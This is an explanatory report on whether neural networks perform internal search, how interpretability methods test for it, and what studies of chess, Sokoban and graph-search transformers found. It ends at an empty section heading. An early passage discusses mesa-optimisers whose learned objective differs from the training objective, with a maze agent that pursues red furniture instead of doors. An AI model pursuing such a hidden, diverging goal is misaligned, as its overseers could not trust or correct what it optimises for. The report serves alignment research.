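# Search processes inside neural networks: what they would be, how to locate them, and what has been found

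## What it means for a network to search

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does a task well. Nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network picks a chess move or the next word of a sentence, and those steps are hard to read off the weights. The network may go straight from input to output by learned rules of thumb, or it may consider several moves, plans or explanations, score them and choose among them, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by search. Programmers have written search into chess and route-finding software for decades. Whether training alone produces search inside a network, and how anyone could tell, are much newer questions, and they are difficult partly because it is hard to say what would count as search.

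### Networks in brief

A network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. This continues until the last layer gives an output, such as a probability for every legal move. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute during it are called activations. Only the activations change from one input to the next, because the weights are fixed once training ends. So if a trained network compares plans during a game, it must represent those plans in its activations and compare them through computations defined by its weights.

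Most language models are transformers, which split the input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. Information moves between positions through attention. An attention head computes how much each position should draw on every other one, then copies over a weighted mix of the information there. Transformers can also process inputs other than text. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero's transformer, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights and treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

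Many search procedures repeat one operation, which suits a recurrent network better than a fixed stack of layers. A transformer runs each layer once per forward pass, whereas a recurrent network feeds its activations back into the same layers and so reuses the same weights at every step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has three main layers, runs them three times for every move, and carries its activations over to the next move.

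### Two programs for one maze

A maze has five rooms and two routes from the start S to the exit E. One route goes through room A and takes two moves, and the other goes through rooms B and C and takes three.

One program for this maze is a table with four entries: in S go to A, in A go to E, in B go to C, in C go to E. Another program holds a map of which rooms connect. From the current room, it traces every route that reaches the exit without visiting a room twice, counts the moves in each, and outputs the first step of the shortest. From S it traces two routes, one of two moves and one of three, and outputs "go to A".

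The two programs give the same move from every room, so an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell which one is running. If we brick up the door between A and E and correct the map, the table still sends the walker to A, where the way is now blocked, but the route-tracer finds the one remaining route, through B.

Testing a network on unfamiliar mazes helps show whether it searches, but doesn't settle the question. A bigger lookup table could also hold entries for the bricked-up maze, and training on millions of mazes might give a network the equivalent of a very big table. Simpler rules can also work in new mazes. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one, without comparing two routes. Failure doesn't rule out search either, because a program that searches with a wrong map will also walk into walls.

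The wall-follower's rule is a heuristic, meaning a rule that maps features of the present input to an output without working out consequences. A network's heuristics are learned. In a chess example from Jenner and colleagues, a network might play a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, purely because of the pattern on the board. They contrast this with look-ahead, which uses some representation of later steps to choose the present one. Look-ahead requires less than search, because it can follow a single line of play without considering any others.

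### Search as a fact about the inside

Much of the later work starts from a definition based on a system's internal process rather than its behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. They don't count an ordinary image classifier as an optimiser either, because training searched for weights that reduce its errors and the finished classifier generally just applies them.

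Training could still produce a network that runs a search of its own, even though no programmer put one in. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the training procedure that produced it the base optimiser. ("Mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta".) The training procedure's objective is the reward or error it works on, while the objective of the network's search is whatever it scores its candidates by. These two objectives need not agree. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The objective "reach something red" would earn the same rewards as "reach a door". In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that scores its routes by redness will competently find its way to the furniture instead of the door. This possibility is one reason people want to know whether a network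 searches. If it does, they may be able to locate the search's goal and perhaps change it.

Another reason is the skill itself. Search can find a good action in a situation that training never covered, and Hubinger and colleagues sketch a small model of when training would favour it. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of that budget, and the remainder goes into tuning fixed habits, spread over all N situations. Each situation then gets

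(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training should settle on the x that makes this largest. If f is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the best x is where f′(x) = N, that is, where one further bit of run-time search costs N bits of training. With a single situation, habits win unless search is very cheap to learn. With a million, search is worth a steep price.

The paper acknowledges that its model makes questionable assumptions. The weakest seems to be that situations have nothing in common, since the single rule of following a wall works in thousands of mazes. The paper also describes how training could favour search even without varied tasks. For one long maze, the full list of turns may take more space to store than a general method for finding routes, so training with a strong enough bias towards short programs could produce a solver of all mazes from one example. A penalty on running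 time would instead favour answers computed in advance.

### Thermostats, missiles and classifiers

Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define. A thermostat is an awkward case because it has an explicitly represented objective, a target temperature stored as a number, but does not search. It just measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off.

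In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) thinks that "optimiser" covers two different clusters. A selection process can try any option in its space, gets feedback on how good each option is, and is judged only on its final output. A control process gets one path through the world, where every action counts and changes what it can do next. Thermostats, plants and heat-seeking missiles are examples of control. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski is not sure that this is right, because a powerful controller might push the world in a bad direction without any internal search, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. Finding that a network does not search would therefore be only partly reassuring. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for the coherent but unsafe goals that worry them.

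Chess programs belong in both clusters. They count as control because they cannot take back a move, but they choose each move by examining many positions that never arise on the board. Leela is built around Monte Carlo tree search, one of the clearest cases of search. The program follows a path down a tree of possible continuations, adds a new position, estimates which side is better there, and passes the estimate back up to the moves that led to it. After many rounds, it plays the move that has come out best. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network in a single forward pass, without the tree search, to see what the network had learned to do by itself.

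Demski's missile may carry a simple model of where its target is heading and compute a course by formula, though he says he is not sure whether actual missiles work this way. Such a device works out consequences without considering any alternatives.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is a borderline case of search for a different reason. It holds one set of weights at a time and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the error. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser, and Demski firmly classes it as selection, but *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) lists it among the processes that not everyone accepts as search. The disagreement seems to be about whether a search can consider candidates one after another or must hold several at once. The same doubt arises for any network that keeps revising a single plan.

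Some definitions of optimisation and search would include even an image classifier, which seems not to search. NicholasKees and janus point out that a classifier takes in an enormous variety of pictures and narrows them, layer by layer, to one class. It therefore optimises, if optimisation means reliable convergence on a small target. It also searches, if search means scoring several candidates and choosing one, because its last layer scores every label and the program outputs the label with the highest score. A language model does the same with every word in its vocabulary, and Leela with every legal move, so this definition would count nearly every network as searching and wouldn't help distinguish those that search from those that don't. The classifier lacks a step that works out what would follow from each option before scoring it.

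Demski ends up doubting his own distinction between selection and control. Every trial in a search uses resources, so a good search has to choose what to try next, and that choosing looks like control. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

### Having a plan and searching for one

Someone who drives to work by the usual road has a plan but may not have compared any roads that morning. Taufeeque and colleagues built this distinction between having a plan and comparing alternatives into their definitions, because earlier researchers had claimed that the Sokoban network plans but had not said precisely what they meant.

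They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Write z for the network's activations now, s for a later state of the game, and a for the action the network will take in that state. The network *causally represents* its plan if some simple model m can predict a from z and s accurately enough, and if altering z also alters the later action in the way m predicts. The first condition shows that the information is present, and the second that the network acts on it. Search also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

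By these standards they found strong evidence of a plan but reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could find neither a representation of how good a plan was nor two plans present at the same time. Later work by part of the team complicates this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced weights that encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a transition model, the component that computes the next state from a state and an action. It also described a form of backtracking, in which the network erases the last steps of a plan that has run into an obstacle and lets an alternative emerge. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by the same researchers for the machine-learning conference ICLR, credits the network with "sort of a value function" and calls it a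 concrete example of a mesa-optimiser. The new evidence changed the verdict, but a looser idea of what counts as a score seems to have contributed too. The "value function" in the slides consists of competing directions that suppress each other until one wins, and it need not contain a single number that represents how good a plan is.

### Candidates in disguise

NicholasKees and janus doubt that the candidates in a network's search would be recognisable as plans or moves, as assumed so far. Chess masters remember positions well because they group pieces into familiar formations, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network may likewise consider compressed objects, such as "a pin against the queen", that correspond to no particular sequence of moves. People also search over constraints. Someone planning a long trip knows that they will probably need to book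 a flight and get to the airport, almost wherever they are going, and a chess player may first look for the threats that any good plan has to meet.

Such shortcuts can rule out many options before the network scores anything resembling a plan. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information. If only 32 of the routes cross the one open bridge, noticing that bridge supplies five of those bits. An experimenter who looks for complete routes in the activations and finds none has ruled out little more than complete routes in the format they looked for.

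*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, goes further and argues that networks contain a messy stack of heuristics that borrow pieces of search and gradually get better, with no point at which search begins. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a tree search but whose instincts draw heavily on years of doing such searches slowly. The essay cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that still plays very well with its tree search switched off, and concedes that either simulated moves or excellent heuristics could explain this. It also concludes that asking whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimisation is not meaningful. That seems premature, because a messy mechanism can still contain some parts of a search and lack others, and experiments can check for those parts.

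A search procedure can generate options, eliminate them, score them, rank them without scores, modify them, merge or split them, regroup them, reread the problem while leaving the options alone, or restrict itself to a few of them. Random generation followed by pruning uses some of these operations. Gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. A definition that covers all three would be roughly that search starts from a set of options, which may be actions, outcomes or points in between, repeatedly turns it into new sets, and stops at one action. This is too general to help anyone examining a network, because it doesn't identify anything specific to look for. It almost includes a thermostat, whose options are "on" and "off". The operations also overlap, since merging two options has the same result as modifying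 one and deleting the other.

### Five criteria

A narrow definition will miss real searches and a wide one will find them everywhere. The practical way out is to ask of each experiment which parts of a search it has shown:

1. The network represents future steps, beyond the action it is about to take.
2. It works out consequences, so that something in the computation says what follows from a step.
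3. It considers several candidates, together or in turn.
4. It scores them, by a number or by some competition that does the same job.
5. It selects one, and the selection determines what it does.

This report assembled the list from the definitions above, and it does not appear in this form in any of their sources. It gives the following results for the awkward cases.

| Case | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
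|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of moves | no | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | no | no | no | no | no |
| Missile steering by formula | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Image classifier | no | no | yes, the labels | yes | yes |
| Gradient descent | no | yes, the error on examples | in turn | yes | keeps the latest |
| Monte Carlo tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The missile and the classifier have all five properties between them, but neither searches for a plan. Finding each property somewhere in a network is therefore not enough to show search. The network must score the same candidates whose consequences it worked out. A study that finds future moves in the activations meets the first criterion. If it also shows that those moves affect the present choice, it has shown look-ahead, but showing search still requires finding the other candidates.

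### When the candidates are hypotheses

A search can be over hypotheses as well as actions. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag that holds one fair coin and one with two heads, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The fair coin would give that result one time in eight, while the two-headed coin would always give it. If both coins were equally likely to be drawn, the odds are now eight to one in favor of the two-headed coin, a probability of 8/9. The candidates in this search are the two hypotheses about which coin was drawn, and their consequences are the tosses each one predicts. The score is fit to the evidence, meaning the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observed tosses.

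Two of the criteria need adjusting for a search over beliefs. The candidates to represent are hypotheses rather than future steps, and an ideal observer need not select one. It assigns the two coins probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, which together make up its belief state, and chooses a coin only when it has to name one. As with the maze, the answer alone doesn't show whether the network searched. A network that answers 8/9 may have weighed the two coins against each other, or it may have learned to give that answer after three heads.

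## How researchers look for search in activations

A network's outputs alone cannot show whether it searched, so researchers have to examine the activations and weights that produced them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. Most studies use both, usually in roughly the order below.

### Inputs that defeat rules of thumb

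A network that can search may not do so on every input. In a maze with a single corridor, for example, it would have no alternatives to compare. Researchers therefore start by collecting inputs on which simple rules should fail. For mazes, they could write down the likely rules (follow the wall, head straight for the exit) and keep only the mazes where all of them fail. Nobody can list all the rules of thumb for chess, so Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller network as a stand-in for them. They discarded every puzzle in which the smaller network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the moves the solver has to find. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because it is unclear which line of play to look for in those cases.

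This step by itself supports none of the five criteria. It makes heuristics a less likely explanation for what the later steps find, but a network with hundreds of times as many weights may have learned better heuristics than the small one. Selecting inputs also narrows the conclusion, because a study of hard puzzles that the network solved correctly cannot show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play or what goes wrong when it fails.

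### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. To look for a plan in a network trained on mazes like the earlier one, a researcher runs it on thousands of mazes, records one layer's activations at the first move, and labels each record with the move the network made two steps later. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adds constants b, and picks the option with the highest score in Wh + b.

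If the probe beats chance, the activations contain information about the later move, which is evidence for the first criterion. Researchers can also train probes to predict the position a move leads to, or the length of a route, to test whether the network represents consequences and scores. Rejected candidates are harder to find because the network's later moves provide labels only for the plan it carried out, so the experimenter has to guess which plans it dropped.

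Activations often preserve much of the input, so a large enough probe may also learn to solve the maze itself. Researchers usually check for this by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. An ideal probe, according to *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), scores high on the trained network and low on the random one. Jenner and colleagues' probe for a later chess move scored 92% on the trained network and 15% on the random copy.

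Another control keeps the trained network but trains the probe on shuffled labels. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the shuffled ones is its selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this control on a parity task, where the answer is odd or even. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, no better than guessing, while those trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

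Low selectivity may reflect a rich representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random grammatical tag and trained probes to predict the tags. Accuracy fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, which should not have happened if accuracy measured only the probe's own power. A representation that keeps words clearly apart probably makes even meaningless labels easier to learn.

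Neither control shows that the probe has found the fact it was trained on. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes that predict "king safety" from the activations of the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe might respond to the number of pieces on the board, which correlates strongly with king safety. Even when the probe has found the right fact, the network may not use it, since the information may be left over from earlier processing and not read by any later layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, then following up with interventions.

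### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on another input. Suppose the maze network is a transformer with a position for each room. The best first move is to A in the original maze and to B in the altered maze, where the door between A and E is bricked up as before. The researcher runs the network on both mazes and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the original maze, overwriting the activations at one place, such as room E in layer 6, with those from the altered maze. The remaining layers run as normal, and the researcher measures how far the probability of moving to A falls. Repeating this for every room and layer shows where the difference between the two mazes affects the answer.

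The map's usefulness depends on how the input is altered. If the two mazes differ everywhere, nearly every patch will have an effect and none will show anything specific about planning. A good alteration is small and changes the best move but leaves shallow cues unchanged. The bricked-up door works because it lies one step beyond the choice the network has to make. Jenner and colleagues automated this by generating small random changes to each chess position. They kept the changes that lowered the full network's probability for the previously best move to below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's.

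In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing how the input is altered, or how the effect is measured, could change the interpretation of the same model. They recommend replacing words with comparable ones, and suspect that some other alterations make a model behave abnormally.

The direction of the patch also matters. Patching altered activations into the original run tests whether the answer depends on the original information at that place, while patching original activations into the altered run tests whether that information is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose the network stores "the door is open" in two places and either copy is enough. Overwriting one copy in the original run will change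 nothing, but restoring one copy in the altered run will bring back the move to A.

If the patched activations represent a later step, a large effect is evidence of look-ahead, meaning that the network uses that step to choose the present one. Patching could also test for scores and selection: if an experimenter found numbers that seemed to hold the length of each route, swapping them should make the network take the longer route. But patching can show where information matters without showing what the information is about. Patching room E would also have an effect if the network had merely learned that bricked-up doors near the exit are a bad sign.

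### Measuring the effect in log-odds

In one of Jenner and colleagues' experiments, a patch lowered the log-odds of the right chess move by 1.88 on average. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. Lowering them by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.153. If the move had a probability of 50% before the patch, its odds would fall from 1 to 0.153 and its probability to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%.

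The same reduction in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts, depending on where it starts:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.153 | 13% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.37 | 58% |
| 99% | 99 | 15.1 | 94% |

The probability falls by 37, 32 and 5 percentage points, so a researcher who measured only probability might think that the patch hardly mattered when the network was confident. Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including at least one measure on a logarithmic scale, where most patching effects are roughly additive.

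### Ablation and matched controls

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The component can be a whole layer, an attention head, or a single entry in a head's attention pattern. A chess network with 64 positions, one for each square, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such entries per head. Zeroing one entry stops the head from moving information from one particular square to another and leaves the rest of the head unchanged. Researchers can use this to test whether information has to move from the square of a later move to the square of the current one.

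Researchers can also try to remove a fact and leave the component in place. Amnesic probing takes the direction w that a probe has learned for the fact and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it, which leaves

h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

If removing a probe's direction lowers the network's performance, the network was probably using the fact that the probe detects. If performance doesn't drop, the fact may survive in other directions, so *Refit the Probe* rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether the network needs the fact. The title suggests training a new probe after the removal to check whether it can still recover the fact.

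Ablating whole components has the same problem. Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, an effect called self-repair, so if removing a component does no harm, that doesn't show the component was inactive. Ablation is also a poor way to find rejected candidates. If the network was going to reject the route through B and C, deleting that route should leave its choice unchanged.

An ablation that harms performance can also mislead. Zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use, so later layers receive activations unlike those in training. Many large changes will make a chess network play worse, whether or not they involve look-ahead. A convincing experiment therefore needs a matched control, an intervention of the same kind and size on a part that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of a later move's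 square in attention heads that specialise in the piece making that move. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

Barez and colleagues propose comparing any ablation with the removal of random components of the same size. They also define a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers the target score by 1.5 and three control scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, its specificity is 1.5/2, or 75%. An ablation that lowered all four scores equally would have a specificity of 25%.

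### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. To steer the maze network towards B, a researcher averages its activations over mazes where it is about to move to B and subtracts the average over mazes where it is about to move to A. The researcher then scales the difference v by a strength α and adds it to the activations h in a new maze, giving h + αv. If the network now moves to B, the vector affects its choice.

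This is weak evidence of planning, because a vector that only raised the output for B would have the same effect in a network that doesn't plan. A better test is to steer the representation of a later step and check whether the earlier step changes to match. No single move leads from S to C, so adding the vector for "C in two moves" should make a network that looks ahead go to B first.

A steering vector that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and strong steering can push activations far outside their usual range. The natural control is a random vector of the same length. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. They found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, commonly produce unnatural activations. Such activations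 don't necessarily invalidate a result, but they mean the experiment may not reveal the network's normal mechanism.

An intervention can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a network's activations include two numbers, u and v. The value of u is 1 when the exit is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Later layers use v but not u, and v is 0 on every natural input. An experimenter patches only the component along the direction halfway between the u and v axes, from a left-exit run with (u, v) = (1, 0) into a right-exit run with (u, v) = (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The patch changes the output by making v nonzero, so the direction appears to represent the exit's location, although v never carried that information.

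Makelov and colleagues showed that patches can succeed through dormant pathways of this kind, but others have disputed how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them. A matched control may miss this problem, because a patch along another direction might not switch on v.

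### The logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's output layer directly to a middle layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. If h is the vector of activations and U is the output matrix, then Uh gives a score for every possible output at that depth. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer language model reads A B C A B. The right continuation, C, enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the end.

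The logit lens gives every output a score at every layer, so some outputs will always rank just below the top one, whether or not the network compared anything. An answer whose score rises and then falls is therefore not necessarily a candidate the network compared with others and rejected. NicholasKees and janus take logit-lens results to suggest that transformers find an answer early and refine it over the remaining layers. That could be a search that revises one candidate at a time, or several heuristics that each adjust the answer a little.

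Middle layers may also store information in a format that the output layer cannot decode correctly. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a translation for each layer, but because it learns to match the network's final output, it can hide the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how small changes to a layer's activations would alter the network's present and later outputs, averaged over many texts. It may therefore detect a word that will matter later even if the model is not about to write it. Barez and colleagues report that it works best in the middle of a network, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens decodes single tokens, so a fragment such as "photo" might belong to several longer words. None of the three lenses shows by itself that the network uses the decoded information, though the Jacobian lens also supplies vectors for steering.

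### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Probes and steering vectors test for things that an experimenter has already thought of. With other methods, researchers first break the activations into parts, then work out what the parts mean. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so they make poor parts.

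A sparse autoencoder converts the activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

|h − D(z)|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where D is the part that rebuilds the activations and λ is the penalty on active entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The features are useful but unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that a feature for "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. If this happened to a feature for "the route through B", a researcher could miss that candidate in the mazes where it mattered.

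An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network but doesn't explain how a layer computed them. A transcoder learns sparse features that predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. After replacing layers throughout the network with transcoders, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single input. Its nodes are active features, and the strength of each edge estimates how much one feature contributes directly to another. In the maze network, a graph might show features for two routes active at once, with one suppressing the other. That would be evidence that the network represents multiple candidate routes and that they compete.

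However, the graph describes the replacement network, which matches the original imperfectly. Completely replacing the layers of an 18-layer language model left its top prediction unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the match exact on a single prompt by adding correction terms and copying the attention patterns from the original run, but the graph then treats those patterns as given. If the network compares its candidates while computing where to attend, the graph will leave out that part of the search. Researchers therefore need to test the graph's edges by intervening in the original network.

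### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. In small networks, researchers can sometimes do this from the weights. A two-layer transformer continues the sequence A B C A B with C using two kinds of attention heads. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and raises C's score as the next token.

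The best place to look for a transition model, such as a rule that moving right adds one to the column number, is in the network's weights. Weights can show what the network would do in any maze, whereas activations on one maze show only what it represents there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues provided evidence of this kind by tracing weights in the Sokoban network.

A description may fit only the examples that inspired it. Causal scrubbing tests a description by replacing activations with activations from other inputs that the description treats as equivalent. For example, if room E's activations record only whether the door from A is open, and it is open in the current maze, then replacing them with those from any other maze where that door is open should leave the network's move unchanged. Even good explanations are usually partial. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanisms researchers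 identify typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### What a negative result covers

A small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. A researcher who looked only for digit carrying would have found nothing and might have concluded that the network had memorised its answers. Similarly, when a linear probe finds no search candidates in a network's activations, this rules out only candidates encoded in a form that a linear probe can decode.

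A simple tool may miss a search that a network performs. Using a very flexible tool does not solve this, because it may find a search that isn't there. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The best safeguard is to try the method first on a network that is known to search. If the method finds no search in that network, its failure to find one in other networks is not informative.

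In the table below, "present" means that a method can show that the network holds the information. "Used" means that the method can show that the output depends on that information, given a matched control. "Suggested" means that the result needs an intervention to confirm it. "Mechanism" means that the method can show how the network does the computation.

| Method | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
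|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs | no | no | no | no | no |
| Probes | present | present | present, if guessed correctly | present | no |
| Activation patching | used | used | used | used | used |
| Ablation | used | used | weak | used | used |
| Steering | used | no | no | used | used |
| Logit lens | present | no | weak | weak | no |
| Sparse features and attribution graphs | present | suggested | present | suggested | suggested |
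| Weights | mechanism | mechanism | mechanism | mechanism | mechanism |

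## Graph search in small transformers

Finding a path through a graph is probably the cleanest test of these methods, because researchers know which algorithms would solve the task and can control every example the network sees. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the rooms and doors of the earlier maze. Breadth-first search explores every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, continuing outward. Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up to the most recent untried branch. The two algorithms should leave different traces in the activations.

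If researchers name the nodes at random and shuffle the list of edges, a label such as "node 17" tells a network nothing beyond which edges the node belongs to, so the network cannot rely on associations it learned elsewhere. Saparov, Kim and He (2024) also point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that the task is equivalent to finding proofs in a simple logic. Statements such as "Alice is a mammal" and "Alice is warm-blooded" are nodes, the rule that leads from one to the other is an edge, and a proof is a path.

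### How far one forward pass can reach

A six-layer transformer performs six rounds of attention before it produces an answer, however wide its layers are. Suppose a path of eight edges runs from node 0 to node 8, and each node's position initially stores only the next node. A network that follows one edge per layer needs eight layers to get from node 0 to node 8.

A transformer can follow a path faster than one edge per layer by joining stretches it has already worked out. On a path from 0 to 8, the first layer joins 0→1 to 1→2, which gives a stretch from 0 to 2, and does the same for 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. The second layer joins those into 0 to 4 and 4 to 8, and the third joins these two. Each layer doubles the reach, so k layers cover 2^k edges, and a path of 1,000 edges takes ten layers instead of 1,000. However, positions all over the graph have to extend their stretches at the same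 time, including many that are irrelevant to the question.

Joining works because attention can fetch information from any position in the input. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts transformers with graph neural networks that pass messages only between adjacent nodes. To tell whether a graph is connected, those networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, whereas a transformer's depth need only grow with the logarithm of the size.

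*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) describes a transformer that decides whether one node in a graph can be reached from another. It uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of size n, which is 30 layers for n = 64 and 38 for n = 1,024. A trained network might need fewer, since these numbers come from one design. If some widely believed conjectures about what shallow circuits can compute are true, no fixed depth is enough for graphs of every size.

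### Depth-first search written out as text

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought). Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of serial steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies transformers that write out a depth-first search node by node, including dead ends.

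They prove that one layer is poorly suited to this task. They measure size as heads × width × bits of precision, which is roughly how much information one attention layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs, where the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes N, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N², while a two-layer transformer needs only order N log N. With 1,000 nodes, and ignoring constant factors, that is a size of one million for one layer and about ten thousand for two.

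The gap arises because the prompt lists each edge as two separate tokens, its source and its target, and the network has to connect them to find where an edge from the current node leads. A single layer cannot pair the tokens and then look up the result, so it has to bring something like the whole edge list to the output position. In a two-layer network, the first layer copies each source onto its target's token, and the second picks out the edges that leave the current node. Ma and Sojoudi claim no such gap in the number of parameters or in running time.

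In the two-layer design, two heads compete in the second layer. One gives each unvisited child of the current node a score of about c₁, while the scores of visited children cancel out. The other gives the previous node on the branch a smaller score of about c₂. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise returns to the previous node. It scores options and selects one, but the scores depend on where the search has already been, not on where an option leads. The search happens in the text, and each forward pass only applies a rule to that text.

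With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can also look ahead by checking whether the goal is within 2^(k−3) edges of a child, or 1 + 2^(k−3) edges of the current node. The distance from the child is one edge for three layers, eight for six and 128 for ten. The network moves to the first child that passes the check, and if none does, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search.

The check only gives a yes or a no. Suppose a five-layer network, with a radius of four, is at a node with two edges, one to the goal, node 9, and one to node 3, which is four edges from the goal. Both children pass, and the network moves to node 3 because it is designed to try lower-numbered nodes first.

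The proofs show that suitable weights exist in a transformer whose width grows with the graph. The look-ahead version also assumes attention without the usual mask, so each position can read later ones. The proofs don't establish whether training would produce the look-ahead.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training finds the plain two-layer search under favourable conditions. They fix the first layer in advance, start the second from carefully chosen symmetric weights, and train on relabelled copies of a single graph. With enough training, the error shrinks towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. They also ran the training and tested the result on 300 random graphs of 16 nodes. The last cases to be solved correctly took about 500 times as much training as the rest. In these cases, the current node had an edge back to the node the search had come from, so both heads added to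 the score for going back.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, had already proved something similar for trees, where only one path connects any two nodes. Their one-layer transformer learns to write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, even for trees it never saw in training. One head finds the next node while the other tracks which stage the network is in. A single layer seems to be enough partly because each input vector already holds both ends of an edge, so the network doesn't have to pair them. The task also requires little search, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the path up never branches.

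### Several frontiers in one vector

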